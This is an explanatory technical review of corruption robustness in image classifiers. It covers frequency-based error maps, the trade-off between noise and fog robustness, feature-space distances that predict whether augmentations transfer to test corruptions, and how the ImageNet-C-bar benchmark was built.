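Ordinary photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so it is a high-frequency corruption relative to the photograph. Blur removes fine detail, so it also mostly affects high frequencies. Fog and contrast changes mostly alter large, smooth regions, which correspond to low frequencies.

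### The error map

Yin and colleagues then measured how much each frequency matters to a trained network:

1. They took a single wave pattern and added it to the test images at a fixed strength, with a random sign, treating each colour channel separately.
2. They recorded the network's error rate on those images.
3. They coloured one point on a map according to that error rate. Slow waves go near the centre of the map and fine ones towards the edge.
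4. They repeated this for every other wave.

The waves typically changed a pixel by 0.125 on CIFAR-10 and by about 0.07 on ImageNet, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some waves at about 0.11 cut an ImageNet network's accuracy to below 10%, although people could still see what was in the pictures.

The map of a plainly trained network has a small area of low error in the centre and high error almost everywhere else, so only the lowest-frequency waves do little harm. Both Gaussian noise training and adversarial training greatly reduce the error towards the edge of the map but shrink the low-error area at the centre. In a separate test with noise restricted to the very lowest frequencies, the plainly trained network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two.

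The next table compares these results with accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Its second column is from *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (Chan, Ong and Tan, 2022), which scored each corruption by how strongly low frequencies outweigh high ones. The accuracies, in percent, are from Yin and colleagues.

| Corruption | Low-frequency score | Plain | Gaussian noise training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
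|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 12.9 | 90 | 72 | 73 | 95 |
| Contrast | 12.1 | 82 | 57 | 77 | 95 |
| Brightness | 12.0 | 95 | 92 | 87 | 96 |
| Snow | 11.5 | 85 | 88 | 83 | 89 |
| Motion blur | 10.6 | 81 | 77 | 80 | 85 |
| Elastic transformation | 10.1 | 86 | 84 | 82 | 87 |
| Pixelation | 8.2 | 73 | 90 | 85 | 71 |
| Gaussian blur | 7.8 | 73 | 79 | 82 | 88 |
| Defocus blur | 7.5 | 85 | 84 | 84 | 92 |
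| Glass blur | 7.0 | 57 | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| JPEG compression | 6.5 | 80 | 91 | 85 | 81 |
| Shot noise | 3.7 | 68 | 92 | 83 | 78 |
| Impulse noise | 3.6 | 54 | 83 | 69 | 86 |
| Clean images | – | 96 | 94 | 87 | 97 |

Training with Gaussian noise gains at least 24 points on shot and impulse noise but loses 18 on fog and 25 on contrast. Adversarial training gains less on noise and loses 17 points on fog.

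### Why gains in one band cost accuracy in another

Networks can recognise the subject of a photograph from either its low frequencies, which carry broad shapes and shading, or its high frequencies, which carry fine detail. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered pictures. The networks classified over 30% of images correctly when only blobs of colour remained, and about 50% when only fine detail that people can hardly see remained. Noise makes fine detail unreliable, so a network trained with noise learns to ignore it and relies more on broad shapes and shading. Other corruptions that spoil only fine detail then do less harm, while fog, which spoils shading, does more.

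This would explain why noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression behave as a group in the experiments with the overlapping score. It also fits Rusak and colleagues' finding that adversarial training nearly eliminated accuracy on fog and contrast but improved it on pixelation and glass blur.

Two further experiments tested this more directly by changing what the network relies on without training it on noise. In one, Yin and colleagues placed a fixed filter in front of an ImageNet network. A filter that removed high frequencies, which carry fine detail, raised accuracy on glass blur from 42% to 60% and lowered it on fog from 57% to 40%. A filter that removed the lowest frequencies raised accuracy on fog to 65% and lowered it on glass blur to 35%.

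In the other, Chan and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective that pushes a network towards low or high frequencies. It acts on the network's Jacobian, which records how much a small change in each pixel would alter the network's loss. They applied the penalty to CIFAR-10 networks that were also undergoing a simple form of adversarial training:

| Penalty pushes towards | Fog | Contrast | Impulse noise | Gaussian noise |
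|---|---|---|---|---|
| High frequencies | 67 | 51 | 58 | 63 |
| Neither (no penalty) | 63 | 44 | 65 | 69 |
| Low frequencies | 57 | 42 | 72 | 77 |

Accuracy on fog and contrast falls as accuracy on noise rises. Some of these figures varied by several points between training runs, but all four columns change in the predicted direction. The trade-off is steeper in some networks than in others. In networks without adversarial training, the penalty that favours low frequencies raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 49% to 54%, lowered accuracy on contrast by less than two points and left accuracy on fog unchanged.

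The training recipe also affects the size of the trade-off. In Yin and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, noise training lowered scores by 10 points on fog and 9 on contrast. In Rusak and colleagues' experiment, it lowered them by only 2 points on fog and not at all on contrast. Yin and colleagues added noise to every training image, whereas Rusak and colleagues left half of each batch clean, which probably let the network keep using fine detail when it was intact. The two studies differ in other ways too, so this explanation is not certain.

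### How broad augmentation can avoid the trade-off

If a network loses accuracy on fog because its training makes one band of frequencies unreliable, training that disturbs many bands in turn should do less damage, because it doesn't teach the network to ignore any one of them. Yin and colleagues tested this with AutoAugment, after removing its brightness and contrast operations. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 86%, against 77% for plain training and 83% for Gaussian noise training, and accuracy on clean images also rose. Hendrycks and colleagues found something similar for AugMix. Networks trained with it kept the plain network's robustness to low-frequency perturbations and made far fewer errors on medium- and high-frequency ones.

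AutoAugment's 13-point gain on contrast calls for some caution, because the policy also includes operations that stretch or equalise an image's range of tones, which is close to changing its contrast. AutoAugment also lost two points on pixelation, and its error map shows that it does worse than the plain network at some frequencies. Yin and colleagues expected that benchmarks would have to change over time for this reason, and warned against overfitting to the held-out corruptions.

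Another way to avoid the trade-off is to train one network for high frequencies and another for low frequencies. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) fine-tuned one ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise and blur and another with contrast changes, then averaged their predictions. They also trained the high-frequency network with a penalty on rapid changes across the output of its first layer. The pair had a lower mCE than a pair of identical networks trained with AugMix and DeepAugment (47.9 against 51.9), and a lower clean error.

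Much of that gain is on corruptions close to the training ones. Gaussian noise and contrast are both ImageNet-C test corruptions. The corruption error fell by 11 points on contrast and by 7 or 8 on each of the three noises, and these four account for more than half of the improvement over the identical pair. The error did not change on fog and snow, and it rose by 7 points on motion blur and 5 on zoom blur. Frequency-based methods can therefore also overfit to the benchmark.

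### Where frequency does not predict transfer

If frequency were the whole explanation, training on any noise with the same spectrum as fog should help with fog. Yin and colleagues made such a noise, matching the average strength of fog at every frequency. Training on it made the network more tolerant of slow waves, as expected, but much worse on fog:

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
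| Plain network | 96 | 95 | 94 | 91 | 74 |
| Trained on fog-like noise | 91 | 87 | 81 | 72 | 46 |

Their explanation is that a network can easily learn to ignore fine detail but not broad structure, which carries most of the content of a photograph. Another likely reason is that the spectrum shows how strong each wave is but not how the waves line up. Random low-frequency waves look like blotches, whereas fog is a pale layer that also lowers the contrast of the scene behind it.

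Transfer does occur at low frequencies when the training change is more similar to the test change. Saikia and colleagues found that, on 100 ImageNet categories, training on contrast changes improved accuracy on fog, frost and brightness without raising the error on clean images.

The table of CIFAR-10-C results has other exceptions. Glass, defocus and Gaussian blur have nearly the same low-frequency score, yet training with Gaussian noise gained 23 points on glass blur and 6 on Gaussian blur, and lost 1 on defocus blur. Mintun and colleagues point out that the glass blur program shuffles neighbouring pixels at random, so it acts more like noise than like blur. A frequency score misses this visual similarity, but researchers can measure it as distance in a network's feature space. Brightness is as low in frequency as contrast, but noise training lost only 3 points on brightness. A brightness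 change adds about the same amount to every pixel, so the object still stands out from its background.

Yin and colleagues also trained networks on all but one of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy rose from 57% to 85% on glass blur and from 54% to 90% on impulse noise, as expected, since the training set included other blurs and noises. Accuracy on contrast rose by 8 points, but accuracy on fog rose by less than 1, although the training set included both contrast and brightness. The plain network already had 90% accuracy on fog, which left less room for improvement, but that was still about 6 points below its clean accuracy.

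Researchers also have some freedom in deciding which frequency band a corruption belongs to. Yin and colleagues treat blur as mainly high-frequency, while later researchers put it in a middle group with snow. Chan and colleagues' score, however, places snow close to brightness. A researcher who groups the corruptions after looking at the results can make the frequency explanation fit better than it should.

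### Later tests of the explanation

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. They measured low-frequency bias as accuracy on images stripped of fine detail, divided by accuracy on clean images. Across the 48 networks, this bias had no meaningful correlation with average robustness to corruptions and other difficult images. Networks with some ability to recognise images from fine detail alone tended to be more robust, though the gains levelled off, and no network recognised more than 9% of images this way.

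This result counts against the idea that pushing networks towards low frequencies makes them more robust in general. It is weaker evidence about the trade-off, because in an average over many corruptions, gains on noise can offset losses on fog. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) supports the same doubt on a small scale. Its low-frequency training penalty raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 0.3 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.6 points.

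In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. Adding patches of Gaussian noise to the training images raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 22% to 49%. Accuracy on fog and contrast rose by about 2 points instead of falling, while accuracy on defocus blur and Gaussian blur fell by 1 to 2 points. The noise covered only part of each image, which again suggests that leaving some of the input clean reduces the trade-off.

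Zhang and colleagues also trained on low-resolution images first and full-resolution ones later. This improved robustness to contrast changes but reduced robustness to noise. Combining this schedule with their other method raised average accuracy over nineteen corruptions from 46.8% to 52.9%. They describe the result as balanced across the frequency spectrum, but about 85% of the gain comes from the four noise corruptions.

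The frequencies a network relies on also depend on the images it classifies. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained networks on images where texture matters more than shape, such as tissue slides, fabrics and types of ground. These networks relied mostly on a few very low frequencies. Mild fog cut their accuracy by up to 70%, whereas mild Gaussian blur hardly affected it. The same fog did little harm on CIFAR-10. Removing the lowest frequencies from both training and test images recovered up to 40% in accuracy on the foggy images. Part of that recovery may come from filtering out the fog itself, because the researchers removed these frequencies after adding the fog.

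*Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap* (Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio, 2024) describes a way to train networks on the kind of waves used to make the error map, by adding one random wave to each colour channel of a training image. On ImageNet, this method beat AugMax, which takes more computation and searches for the hardest mixture of image operations, by 1.6 points on clean images and 4.1 on corrupted ones. But a network trained on these waves will do well on an error map made from them, so the map is no longer a held-out test for it.

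### Occlusion, geometry and structured weather

The error map measures how well a model tolerates a repeating pattern that covers the whole image. This suits noise and, to a lesser extent, blur, for which the filter experiments support a mechanism. The border and square patch of Laugros and colleagues damage images differently. A plain square has a flat interior and sharp edges, so it changes both low and high frequencies. The harm depends mostly on which part of the object the square hides, and the map does not record position.

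Elastic transformation moves parts of the image instead of adding a pattern to it, so the frequencies of the difference between the corrupted and original images depend on the image itself. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the noise patches and the low-resolution start each changed accuracy on elastic transformation by less than one point, but changed accuracy on Gaussian noise by more than two. Wave patterns are even less able to imitate changes of viewpoint. Saikia and colleagues' pair of specialist models reduced error only from 72.3% to 70.8% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual poses and backgrounds.

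Snow and fog are in between. Their average spectra are easy to calculate, but the fog-like noise experiment shows that training a network on noise with the same average spectrum as fog can make it less accurate on fog.

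## Measuring similarity between training augmentations and test corruptions

Noise with the same spectrum as fog does not look like fog, so a measure of similarity needs more than frequency. Mintun and colleagues compared image changes by their effect on a trained network, starting with a small experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained several networks, each with a single type of image operation, and tested them all on motion blur, which was not in any of their training images. Networks trained with geometric operations, such as shifting the picture sideways, did clearly better than a network trained on ordinary images, while those trained with colour operations did not.

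This happens because the researchers, as in AugMix, overlaid several randomly altered copies of each picture. Copies shifted by different amounts produce a smear much like motion blur, so a researcher can remove motion blur from the training operations and unknowingly reintroduce something very close to it.

Mintun and colleagues measure the similarity between training augmentations and test corruptions using one trained network for all comparisons, whereas the overlapping score requires training a new network for each corruption.

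### Image changes as points in feature space

The method turns each image change into a point, so that the distance between two points shows how similar the changes are.

1. Train a classifier on clean images with only routine augmentation, so that it has not adapted to any of the changes under study.
2. Feed it a picture and record the values in its last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which it calculates its answer. These are the picture's features.
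3. Alter the picture, record the features again, and subtract the original ones.
4. Do the same for a fixed set of pictures and average the differences.

In symbols,

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\right]$$

where $t$ is one particular change, such as a shift of three pixels to the left, $x$ is a picture, $\hat f(x)$ is its features, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over pictures. Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to each picture and leaves the typical effect of the change. Two programs may alter quite different pixels, but if they shift the features by the same amount in the same direction, their points coincide.

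### Distance between averages and distance to the nearest sample

An augmentation scheme makes many different random changes, so it corresponds to a cloud of points. A corruption does too, because its pattern of noise or fog varies from image to image. Mintun and colleagues compared two ways of measuring the distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption.

One is the distance between the centres of the two clouds, where a centre is the average of all the points in a cloud. Let $\mu_a$ be the scheme's centre and $\mu_c$ the corruption's. They call this distance MMD, after maximum mean discrepancy, a standard statistic of which this is a simple version:

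$$d_{\text{MMD}} = \left\lVert \mu_a - \mu_c \right\rVert$$

The other is the minimal sample distance, or MSD. The researcher draws a finite sample $\mathbb{A}$ of augmentations and finds the one nearest to the corruption's centre:

$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \left\lVert f(a) - \mu_c \right\rVert$$

MMD and MSD can disagree sharply, as a made-up example with two features shows. Suppose a corruption's average effect is the point (4, 0). A narrow augmentation scheme always produces a change at (2, 0), so its MMD and MSD are both 2. A broad scheme produces a change at (4, 0) in 10% of samples and at (0, 3) in the other 90%. Its centre is (0.4, 2.7), so its MMD is $\sqrt{3.6^2 + 2.7^2} = 4.5$. Its MSD is 0 because some of its samples land exactly on the corruption's average. The narrow scheme is therefore closer to the corruption by MMD but farther from it by MSD.

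The broad scheme should do better on this corruption if a network can learn from rare examples. To check this, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of impulse noise, MMD rose linearly, but MSD and the network's error both stayed low until the share was almost zero. However, the training images contained the test corruption itself, so the experiment shows that rare examples of it are enough, but not whether examples of similar corruptions would be.

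MMD is still useful for identifying narrow augmentation schemes. Mintun and colleagues found that Patch Gaussian has a low MMD to the noise corruptions and a high MMD to all the others, so they expected it to help less on corruptions unlike noise. AutoAugment includes contrast and brightness operations, but its MMD to those two corruptions is not low because it also includes many other operations.

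### The study of 512 augmentation schemes

For the main test, Mintun and colleagues formed every combination of nine simple operations from AugMix, five geometric and four affecting colour, which gave $2^9 = 512$ schemes. They trained a WideResNet-40-2, a 40-layer network common in CIFAR-10 research, with each scheme and measured its error on the fifteen CIFAR-10-C corruptions. They computed the features with another WideResNet-40-2, trained with routine augmentation only. For each MSD, they averaged over 100 images and 100 random instances of the corruption, and searched 100,000 sampled augmentations for the nearest one. Drawing different images and instances changed a typical distance by about 5%.

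They then calculated the rank correlation between MSD and error, which is 1 if ranking the schemes by MSD and by error gives the same order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The last column gives the results with features from a different network, VGG-19.

| Corruption | Features from WideResNet | Features from VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Motion blur | 0.86 | 0.81 |
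| Shot noise | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Defocus blur | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Zoom blur | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Elastic transformation | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Glass blur | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Fog | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Frost | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Snow | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Pixelation | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| JPEG compression | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Brightness | 0.27 | 0.08 |

With the WideResNet features, the correlation is above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. It is strong for impulse noise and motion blur and weaker for others. At a rank correlation of 0.66, distance accounts for less than half of the variation in the error ranking ($0.66^2 \approx 0.44$).

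Some of the closest pairs of augmentations and corruptions look similar. Solarize, a colour operation, and impulse noise both add bright pixels to an image, and augmentation schemes that include solarize are much closer to impulse noise than schemes without it. Schemes that include sideways shifts are likewise much closer to motion blur. Neither operation brings a scheme much closer to the other corruption.

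Mintun and colleagues also calculated the distances for three published methods, Patch Gaussian, AutoAugment and AugMix, and found that they mostly follow the same trend. Patch Gaussian is close to the noise corruptions, as expected, and to the noise-like glass blur. AutoAugment is close to contrast and defocus blur. The researchers deliberately left in its contrast and blurring operations, so in this case MSD correctly detected a known overlap. For fog, however, AutoAugment's distance did not predict its error.

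Of the fifteen corruptions, brightness is the one for which similarity most clearly fails to predict error. Mintun and colleagues suggest that brightness is a single property that varies greatly between ordinary pictures, so the features may represent a change in it poorly. Another likely reason is that there was little difference in error to predict. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, brightness changes lowered a plain CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by only about one point, and when all schemes do nearly equally well, chance differences between training runs can change their ranking.

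That explanation does not apply to pixelation and JPEG compression, which reduced the same network's accuracy far more. Training with noise recovered most of that loss. Some kind of similarity probably matters for these two corruptions, but MSD captures little of it.

### Does similarity cause the gain?

The 512 schemes differ in their number of operations as well as in their similarity to each corruption. A scheme with eight operations has more chances than a scheme with one to produce a sample near any given corruption. Training on eight operations might also make a network more robust for an unrelated reason, such as discouraging it from memorising its training images. MSD and error would then both fall as operations were added, even if similarity had no effect on robustness.

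The motion-blur experiment is evidence against this, because each of its schemes used a single operation type and only the geometric ones helped. In a more direct test, Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 random transformations from AugMix, sorted them by distance to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and trained networks on only the closest, only the farthest or a random selection.

Training on about 100 of the transformations closest to the test corruptions was enough to beat ordinary AugMix training, which produces some 5 million different transformations. The gain was only about one percentage point, even though every training image had a transformation chosen for its closeness to the test. Training on the farthest transformations instead lowered performance by about five points. A random selection needed about 1,000 transformations to match ordinary AugMix.

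All the transformations came from the same nine operations, so this is good evidence that similarity to the test corruptions matters in itself. But the transformations farthest from the test corruptions could also be the most extreme ones, which destroy more of the picture, so the network learns less from them.

If the small gain from the closest transformations means that a network needs only occasional examples near each corruption, a researcher can add operations aimed at many other corruptions without losing much on the original ones. That would explain why broad schemes tend to transfer to unfamiliar corruptions better than narrow ones.

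Mintun and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit requires learning. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale the activity inside the network using averages recorded in training. They took a network trained on ordinary images and replaced only those averages with ones recorded on augmented images. MSD still correlated well with the error, though less strongly than after full training. An augmentation similar to the corruption may therefore help partly by resetting the network's internal scales to suit the corrupted images.

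### What the features miss

Distances in feature space depend on the network that supplies the features, and the VGG-19 check is partly reassuring. With VGG-19 features, the same three corruptions have the weakest correlations and most of the others change little, although only ten correlations now exceed 0.6. Both networks are convolutional classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, so their features may miss the same differences between images.

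Mintun and colleagues found a probable weakness in their own feature space. They used it to build new corruptions unlike those of ImageNet-C, and one of these, "blue noise sample", was far from the benchmark in that space although it is conceptually similar to impulse noise. They suggest that the features may separate the two because one adds dark pixels and the other bright ones. MSD correlated well with error on many of the new CIFAR-10 corruptions, which were not used to design it, but poorly on some, such as "inverse sparkles".

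MSD also doesn't account for style transfer. Training on Stylized-ImageNet improves the ImageNet-C score, although its images don't resemble any of the fifteen corruptions. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that Stylized-ImageNet disrupts texture, which helps mostly against high-frequency corruptions. So an augmentation can be far from the benchmark's corruptions by MSD and still improve the score.

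The Fréchet Inception distance (FID), normally used to judge computer-generated pictures, compares the averages and spreads of the features of two image collections. In *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier claim that generated images with a low FID to the originals make better training data. Restyling all their generated CIFAR-10 images with style transfer raised the FID from 2.5 to 52. On CIFAR-100, however, accuracy on clean and corrupted images peaked when they restyled 40 to 50% of the generated images, which gave an FID of 10 to 13 instead of 3.3. Like MMD, FID measures the distance between whole collections, and here too it was a poor guide to the value of the training images.

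### A related measurement on ImageNet

*PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) is the closest later work to a re-test of MSD. It introduces an augmentation method that applies random filters, smooth warps and colour changes to an image and mixes the results with the original. *PRIME* also measures how close the augmented images are to the ImageNet-C corruptions, using features from SimCLRv2, a network trained on unlabelled images.

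They made all 75 corrupted versions and 100 augmented versions of each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. For every corrupted picture, they found the nearest augmented version of the same picture. MSD instead averages the effect of each augmentation or corruption over many pictures before measuring distances. The table gives the distances in thousandths and the mCE of a ResNet-50 trained with each method.

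| Training | Average distance | Median distance | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 25.4 | 6.4 | 76.7 |
| AugMix | 17.5 | 2.6 | 65.3 |
| PRIME | 7.7 | 1.6 | 57.5 |

The order agrees with Mintun and colleagues' finding on a larger collection of images and with a different feature extractor. But three methods are too few to establish a correlation, and they differ in other ways. For example, the AugMix network was also trained to give similar answers for different versions of a picture, and the PRIME network was not. The averages are several times the medians, so some corruptions remain far from every augmented picture.

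Modas and colleagues also found augmentations that resemble test corruptions, as in the motion-blur experiment. Mixing warped copies of a picture produces an effect very similar to zoom blur, and mixing recoloured copies produces grain. On 100 ImageNet categories, training with the colour changes alone raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on the noise corruptions from 27% to 67%, although the researchers added no noise in training. They left noise out of PRIME because most corruption benchmarks disallow it.

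Modas and colleagues think the small distances partly explain why PRIME works so well. If similarity produces the gain, the same distances are also a reason for caution about PRIME's ImageNet-C score. PRIME may cover a wide range of possible corruptions, or it may cover the fifteen in ImageNet-C especially well, and we cannot tell which from distances to ImageNet-C alone.

### Can an augmentation reproduce the corruption?

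Another approach is to tune an augmentation method to imitate each corruption and measure how close it gets. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021) tried this with image-to-image networks in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*. Their training method, AdversarialAugment, adjusts such a network's parameters within limits to produce the images that most mislead the classifier.

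They prove that an idealised version of this training works if the augmentations cover every corruption that occurs later and never change what the picture shows. To test the coverage condition, they took 640 CIFAR-10 pictures and adjusted the networks to turn each clean picture into its corrupted copy. They measured the match by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures. A network built to enlarge images averaged 0.91 over the fifteen corruptions, and one built to compress them averaged 0.84. Both did badly on brightness and snow.

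Good imitation did not guarantee good training. The table gives errors on CIFAR-10 in percent.

| Training | Clean images | All 15 corruptions | Weather corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.8 | 29.4 | 19.8 |
| With the enlarging network | 6.6 | 15.5 | 10.8 |
| With the compressing network | 24.8 | 29.2 | 31.7 |

The compressing network imitated fog, frost and snow better than the enlarging network, yet training with it gave almost three times the error on weather corruptions. Calian and colleagues suspect that it blurs such small pictures too severely, which fits the high error on clean images. The imitations also came from separate tuning, and the pictures generated during training may never have looked like them. A network's ability to imitate a corruption therefore helps only if similar pictures appear in training and the rest of the training images remain usable.

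### Distances to the clean image

Several measures compare augmented images with clean ones and don't use the test corruptions. *Affinity and Diversity* (Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues, 2020) proposed two. Affinity is high when augmentation changes the data little for a trained network. *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (2024) defines it as a network's accuracy on augmented validation images divided by its accuracy on the ordinary ones. Diversity is how varied the augmented images are. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that neither measure alone predicts how much an augmentation improves accuracy on ordinary test images, but the two together do. Neither measure shows whether a method overlaps with ImageNet-C.

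*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, by Yoo and Yoon, argues that an augmentation protects against corruption in general if it produces many images whose pixel values are very close to the original's. In the paper's analysis, training on a dense cluster of such images leads to a network whose error barely changes when its weights change slightly, which limits its error on shifted data. The argument does not depend on how closely the augmentation resembles a particular corruption.

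Their own results only partly support it. In the table, "near" is the percentage of augmented images within a small distance of the original (0.1 for CIFAR-100 and 40 for ImageNet, whose images are much larger). "Change" is the error on the corrupted test set minus the error with plain training, in points, so negative numbers are improvements. RandAugment applies randomly chosen operations, and PixMix mixes images with fractals and similar patterns.

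| Augmentation | CIFAR-100: near | CIFAR-100-C: change | ImageNet: near | ImageNet-C: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 2.02 | −16.4 | 1.13 | 0.0 |
| RandAugment | 0.61 | −12.5 | 0.34 | −2.5 |
| PixMix | 0.12 | −23.9 | 0.54 | −7.9 |
| DeepAugment | 0.00 | +3.3 | 1.10 | −12.7 |
| Style augmentation | 0.00 | +11.9 | 0.01 | +6.2 |

Methods that produce almost no images near the original do worse than plain training, as the theory predicts. DeepAugment fits especially well, since it produces no nearby images on CIFAR-100 but many on ImageNet, and helps only on ImageNet. Yoo and Yoon also conclude that more nearby images bring a larger gain, but the table doesn't support this. On CIFAR-100, PixMix produces far fewer nearby images than AugMix but gains more. On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment have almost the same share of nearby images, but only DeepAugment gains. AugMix's lack of gain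 there is odd, since other researchers have found that it lowers ResNet-50's mCE by about eleven points. Nearby images may be necessary for any gain, and similarity to the corruptions may help determine its size.

### Recent perceptual distances

Newer work on perceptual distance mostly measures how much a corrupted image differs from its clean original. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) measures visible change on a continuous scale. The five fixed severities of ImageNet-C cover less of that scale than test images generated across the whole range, and this narrower coverage can distort the average accuracy.

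*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) proposes "projected displacement", a distance meant to separate changes that leave a picture's subject intact from changes that replace it. It measures how far a change pushes a picture towards training pictures from other categories. The paper compares it with DreamSim, a network-based distance tuned on human judgements of similarity, and with the largest change to any single pixel value. The test covered 30 corruptions from ImageNet-C and the newer set built by Mintun and colleagues, at five severities, on 5,000 pictures each.

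On the largest-pixel measure, many harmless corruptions scored as high as changes that turned one subject into another. Projected displacement and DreamSim separated most corruptions from such changes, and both mostly rose with severity. On these measures, weather corruptions consistently scored higher than noise of the same nominal severity.

Muthukumar and colleagues measure both distances from the clean image, so neither can replace MSD. Noise and fog could be equally far from a clean image but in quite different directions, and we could then infer little about one from training on the other. Predicting transfer requires the distance from the augmentation to the corruption. Computing that distance with DreamSim's features instead of the CIFAR-10 classifier's would help show whether MSD's failures come from the features or from the idea of predicting transfer from distance.

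### Re-testing on newer networks

No one appears to have repeated the 512-scheme correlation on full ImageNet, on vision transformers or on networks pretrained on web images. The compute required is a plausible reason. Mintun and colleagues report that each CIFAR-10 network took up to an hour to train on one GPU, so all 512 took at most about 500 GPU-hours. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet took them about 20 hours on eight GPUs, so 512 of them would need about 82,000 GPU-hours. Testing a few dozen well-chosen schemes would be feasible and could still show whether the correlation holds.

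Pretraining on web images also makes MSD harder to interpret, a problem that did not arise in the original study. MSD measures the distance between a known augmentation scheme and a corruption, but a pretrained network may have learned to tolerate blur or compression from its pretraining images. Its error could then be low even when the augmentations are far from the corruption.

Calculating MSD for a new method on CIFAR-10 is much easier, since collecting the features takes about an hour on one processor and the code is public. Researchers can still decide by judgement which augmentations are too close to the test. For example, *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) trained a detector of abnormal images twice, once with every augmentation and once without the zoom, brightness and colour operations that resembled its test changes. It based its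 conclusions about robustness on the second version, but kept blur and noise in that version's training and acknowledged that these may have contributed to the result.

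## ImageNet-C-bar, a test set of dissimilar corruptions

If augmentation methods do well on ImageNet-C partly because their training images resemble its corruptions, their advantage should shrink on dissimilar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues tested this prediction with a second set of corrupted ImageNet pictures, ImageNet-C-bar (originally written with a bar over the C). It has ten corruptions at five severities each, and a CIFAR-10 version has its own selection of ten.

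### Choosing the corruptions

The researchers followed a fixed procedure to choose the new corruptions, because the test would mean little if the corruptions were simply harder or if the researchers had picked ones they knew would hurt particular methods.

1. **Write candidates.** They adapted 30 corruption programs from image filters and noise generators available online. The programs warp, blur, recolour, add noise to or partly hide the picture. Each has ten severities, and a person can still make out the subject at all of them.
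2. **Match the difficulty.** They tested a plainly trained network on all 30 and combined the severities into groups of five, so that the network's error varied across a group about as much as it does in ImageNet-C. A candidate test set was ten such groups from ten different corruptions. They kept it only if the network's average error was within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C.
3. **Measure the distance to ImageNet-C.** They placed each corruption in the feature space described in the previous section, found the closest ImageNet-C corruption, and averaged these distances over the candidate set.
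4. **Keep the farthest ten.** They ranked the 30 corruptions by how much each one added, on average, to the distance of the sets containing it, and kept the top ten.

In symbols, the distance of a candidate set from ImageNet-C is

$$d = \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\min_{c'} \left\lVert \mu_c - \mu_{c'} \right\rVert\right]$$

where $c$ runs over the new corruptions, $c'$ runs over those of ImageNet-C, and $\mu$ is a corruption's average effect on the features. Because of the minimum, a new blur that is 2 units from defocus blur and 9 units from fog counts as only 2 units away. A corruption must be unlike all fifteen to score highly.

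The second step matters because more destructive corruptions usually move the features farther. Without a limit on difficulty, the procedure would probably have selected the most damaging corruptions at their highest severities.

There are about 30 million ways to choose ten corruptions from 30, even before choosing severities, so Mintun and colleagues sampled 100,000 candidate sets. They ran the procedure five times for ImageNet and ten times for CIFAR-10 and averaged the rankings. They fixed the procedure before looking at any augmentation method's results, and the networks they used for it were trained with only routine augmentation.

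The ten corruptions are the farthest from ImageNet-C among the 30 that the researchers wrote, but they may not be very far compared with all the ways a photograph can be corrupted. The distances also depend on the features of one kind of network.

### What the ten look like

The table describes the ten corruptions and gives the average error in percent for a ResNet-50 with standard training and for one trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix, the strongest combination that Mintun and colleagues tested.

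| Corruption | Appearance | Plain | DeepAugment + AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue noise sample | Dark pixels scattered evenly over the picture | 68.6 | 34.9 |
| Plasma noise | Irregular, cloud-like pattern | 71.7 | 67.9 |
| Checkerboard | Squares of a grid hide parts of the picture | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| Concentric sine waves | Light and dark rings around a centre | 84.7 | 69.7 |
| Single-frequency noise | Repeating pattern with one fixed spacing | 79.0 | 48.0 |
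| Brown noise | Noise that varies slowly, in broad blotches | 37.5 | 35.2 |
| Perlin noise | Smooth random texture, as in computer-drawn clouds | 34.3 | 30.6 |
| Sparkles | Bright bursts of light | 32.4 | 32.9 |
| Inverse sparkles | Inverted form of the sparkle effect | 76.7 | 74.3 |
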